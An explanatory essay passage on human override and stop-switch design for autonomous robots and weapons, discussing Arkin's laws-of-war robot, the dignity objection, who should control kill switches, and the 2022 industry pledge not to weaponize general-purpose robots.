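Human intervention can also cause harm. When a cooling failure shut down a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, backup pumps started automatically. The operators mistakenly thought too much water was flowing and switched the pumps off. As Elish recounts, over a third of the uranium core melted.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks people are a similar weak point in war. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* argues that robots might eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger, fear or wish for revenge. It may have better sensors and combine information faster, and it needn't ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988. If robots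 did save civilians, Arkin adds, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

Arkin expects success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow missions. In a later article, he gives room clearing and guarding the Korean demilitarised zone as examples. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and he insists that a human must always bear responsibility.

His design for a robot that follows the laws of war has two overrides, according to Communications of the ACM. One works like a big red "don't shoot" button. The other lets people order the robot to fire after it has refused, but only once it has explained its refusal and two people have then signed off. A report goes to military lawyers afterwards.

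It makes sense to treat an override that stops an attack differently from one that orders an attack. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 civilians and would wrongly attack ten. A supervisor who can only stop attacks, and who catches half of these, reduces the wrongful attacks to five. If he can also order the robot to fire, and wrongly does so in 1% of the 990 cases where it held back, he adds about ten attacks. The total is then about 15, compared with ten if nobody had supervised the robot. Requiring a second person with the same error rate to approve each order would cut the extra attacks to about 0.1, but only if the two judge independently, which two soldiers under the same pressure may not do.

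A "don't shoot" button can do harm too, for instance if using it lets an attacker through. But it can't make the robot shoot a civilian it would have spared, so Arkin's argument gives little reason to leave it out.

The biggest weakness of Arkin's case that robots could outperform soldiers is the lack of evidence that any robot does. He had tested his system only in simulation and says it's far from ready for the field. Evidence would have to come from trials that compare the robot with people doing the same job and that include surrendering soldiers, wounded people and civilians with tools that look like weapons.

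The comparison should also include remote operators. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot early because he fears for his life, but a pilot steering a drone from ten kilometres away has much less to fear. Remote control thus provides part of the benefit that Arkin expects from autonomy, though not all of it, because, as he points out, drone operators have also committed abuses.

The objection from dignity would apply even to a perfectly accurate robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise it as the view that letting a machine control a person's life or death is wrong in principle. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, based a version of it on respect for the enemy. According to a 2016 response, also called *Robots and Respect*, he claims that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers or even convey disrespect. The response argues that widely accepted weapons are no different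 in this regard.

An artillery shell can't recognise anyone's humanity. Defenders of the dignity objection can reply that the gunner might, but he often can't see whom he is shelling. If autonomous weapons killed two civilians where soldiers would have killed five, it would be hard to justify the three additional deaths on the grounds that being killed by a soldier is more dignified.

### Who may press the switch

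Designers can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance who can stop a robot, who can restart it and who can tell it what to do. These powers needn't belong to the same people.

A bystander only needs to be able to stop the robot. A large button on a robot mower lets a visitor do this, and a prankster who presses it does little damage. On a humanoid helping someone out of bed, the same button should make the robot lower the person before switching off. Bystanders near a weapon have no such button and depend on the operator and on limits designers build in.

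The owner needs all three powers, but shouldn't be able to disable safeguards that protect other people, such as the start-up step that Omron forbids customers to bypass.

Whether the maker should keep a remote switch is less clear. A software fault can affect every robot of a model at once. If it makes each robot injure someone once in 10,000 days on average, a fleet of 10,000 would cause about one injury a day. If a recall took a month to stop the robots, there would be about 30 injuries, and a remote stop could prevent nearly all of them. But an intruder could use the same switch to stop the whole fleet, or the maker could use it to disable a product for commercial reasons, as may have happened to the owner of the iLife vacuum.

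A reasonable compromise would let the maker put robots into a safe state but not steer them. The owner would see who had stopped the robot and why, and could appeal to a regulator. The robot should keep working if its owner declines to share data. A maker that keeps such a switch takes on more responsibility, because it has less excuse if it learns of a dangerous fault and does nothing.

Governments may also want a switch, since police might need to stop a robot used in a crime. But a master switch for every robot in a country would attract hackers, and a government could use it against peaceful opponents. An army is unlikely to accept a switch held by the foreign state that sold it a weapon. A stop order for one robot, approved by a judge and carried out by the maker, would be less risky, but it might come too late in an emergency.

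### The pledge not to arm robots

Designers can also refuse to let their robots carry weapons. In an October 2022 letter, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reproduces the letter, and Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes it as the result of a year of discussions.

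The letter mentions people who had publicised their own attempts to arm commercial robots. It doesn't object to "existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws, so it isn't a general rejection of military robots. It includes no penalty or outside inspection.

The technical features would be hard to build. A robot that can carry a 3.5 kg camera can carry a rifle of the same weight. It could detect the recoil, but a 4-gram bullet leaving at 900 metres per second pushes a robot and rifle weighing 36 kg together backwards at only

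0.004 × 900 / 36 = 0.1 metres per second,

about as much as a light shove, and by then the first shot has gone. A maker could disable the robot remotely after seeing a video of it with a gun, but that requires the kind of remote switch that worries owners.

Since signing the letter, Boston Dynamics has backed a Massachusetts bill, introduced in 2023, to restrict the arming of robots. Agility and ANYbotics sell their robots mainly for warehouses, factories and industrial inspection, which fits the pledge but would probably have been their main business anyway. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics, another signatory, in December 2022, and Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath, also a signatory, in 2023. The letter doesn't say whether it binds new owners.

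Unitree's robots have tested the pledge the most. In 2023, US Marines fired a rocket launcher from what appeared to be a Unitree robot dog, and in 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers with a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled another Unitree model. Neither these cases nor the Pentagon's 2026 listing of the company shows that Unitree supplied the weapons or approved their use. The pledge doesn't bind buyers, so they can arm a robot even if its maker keeps its promise.
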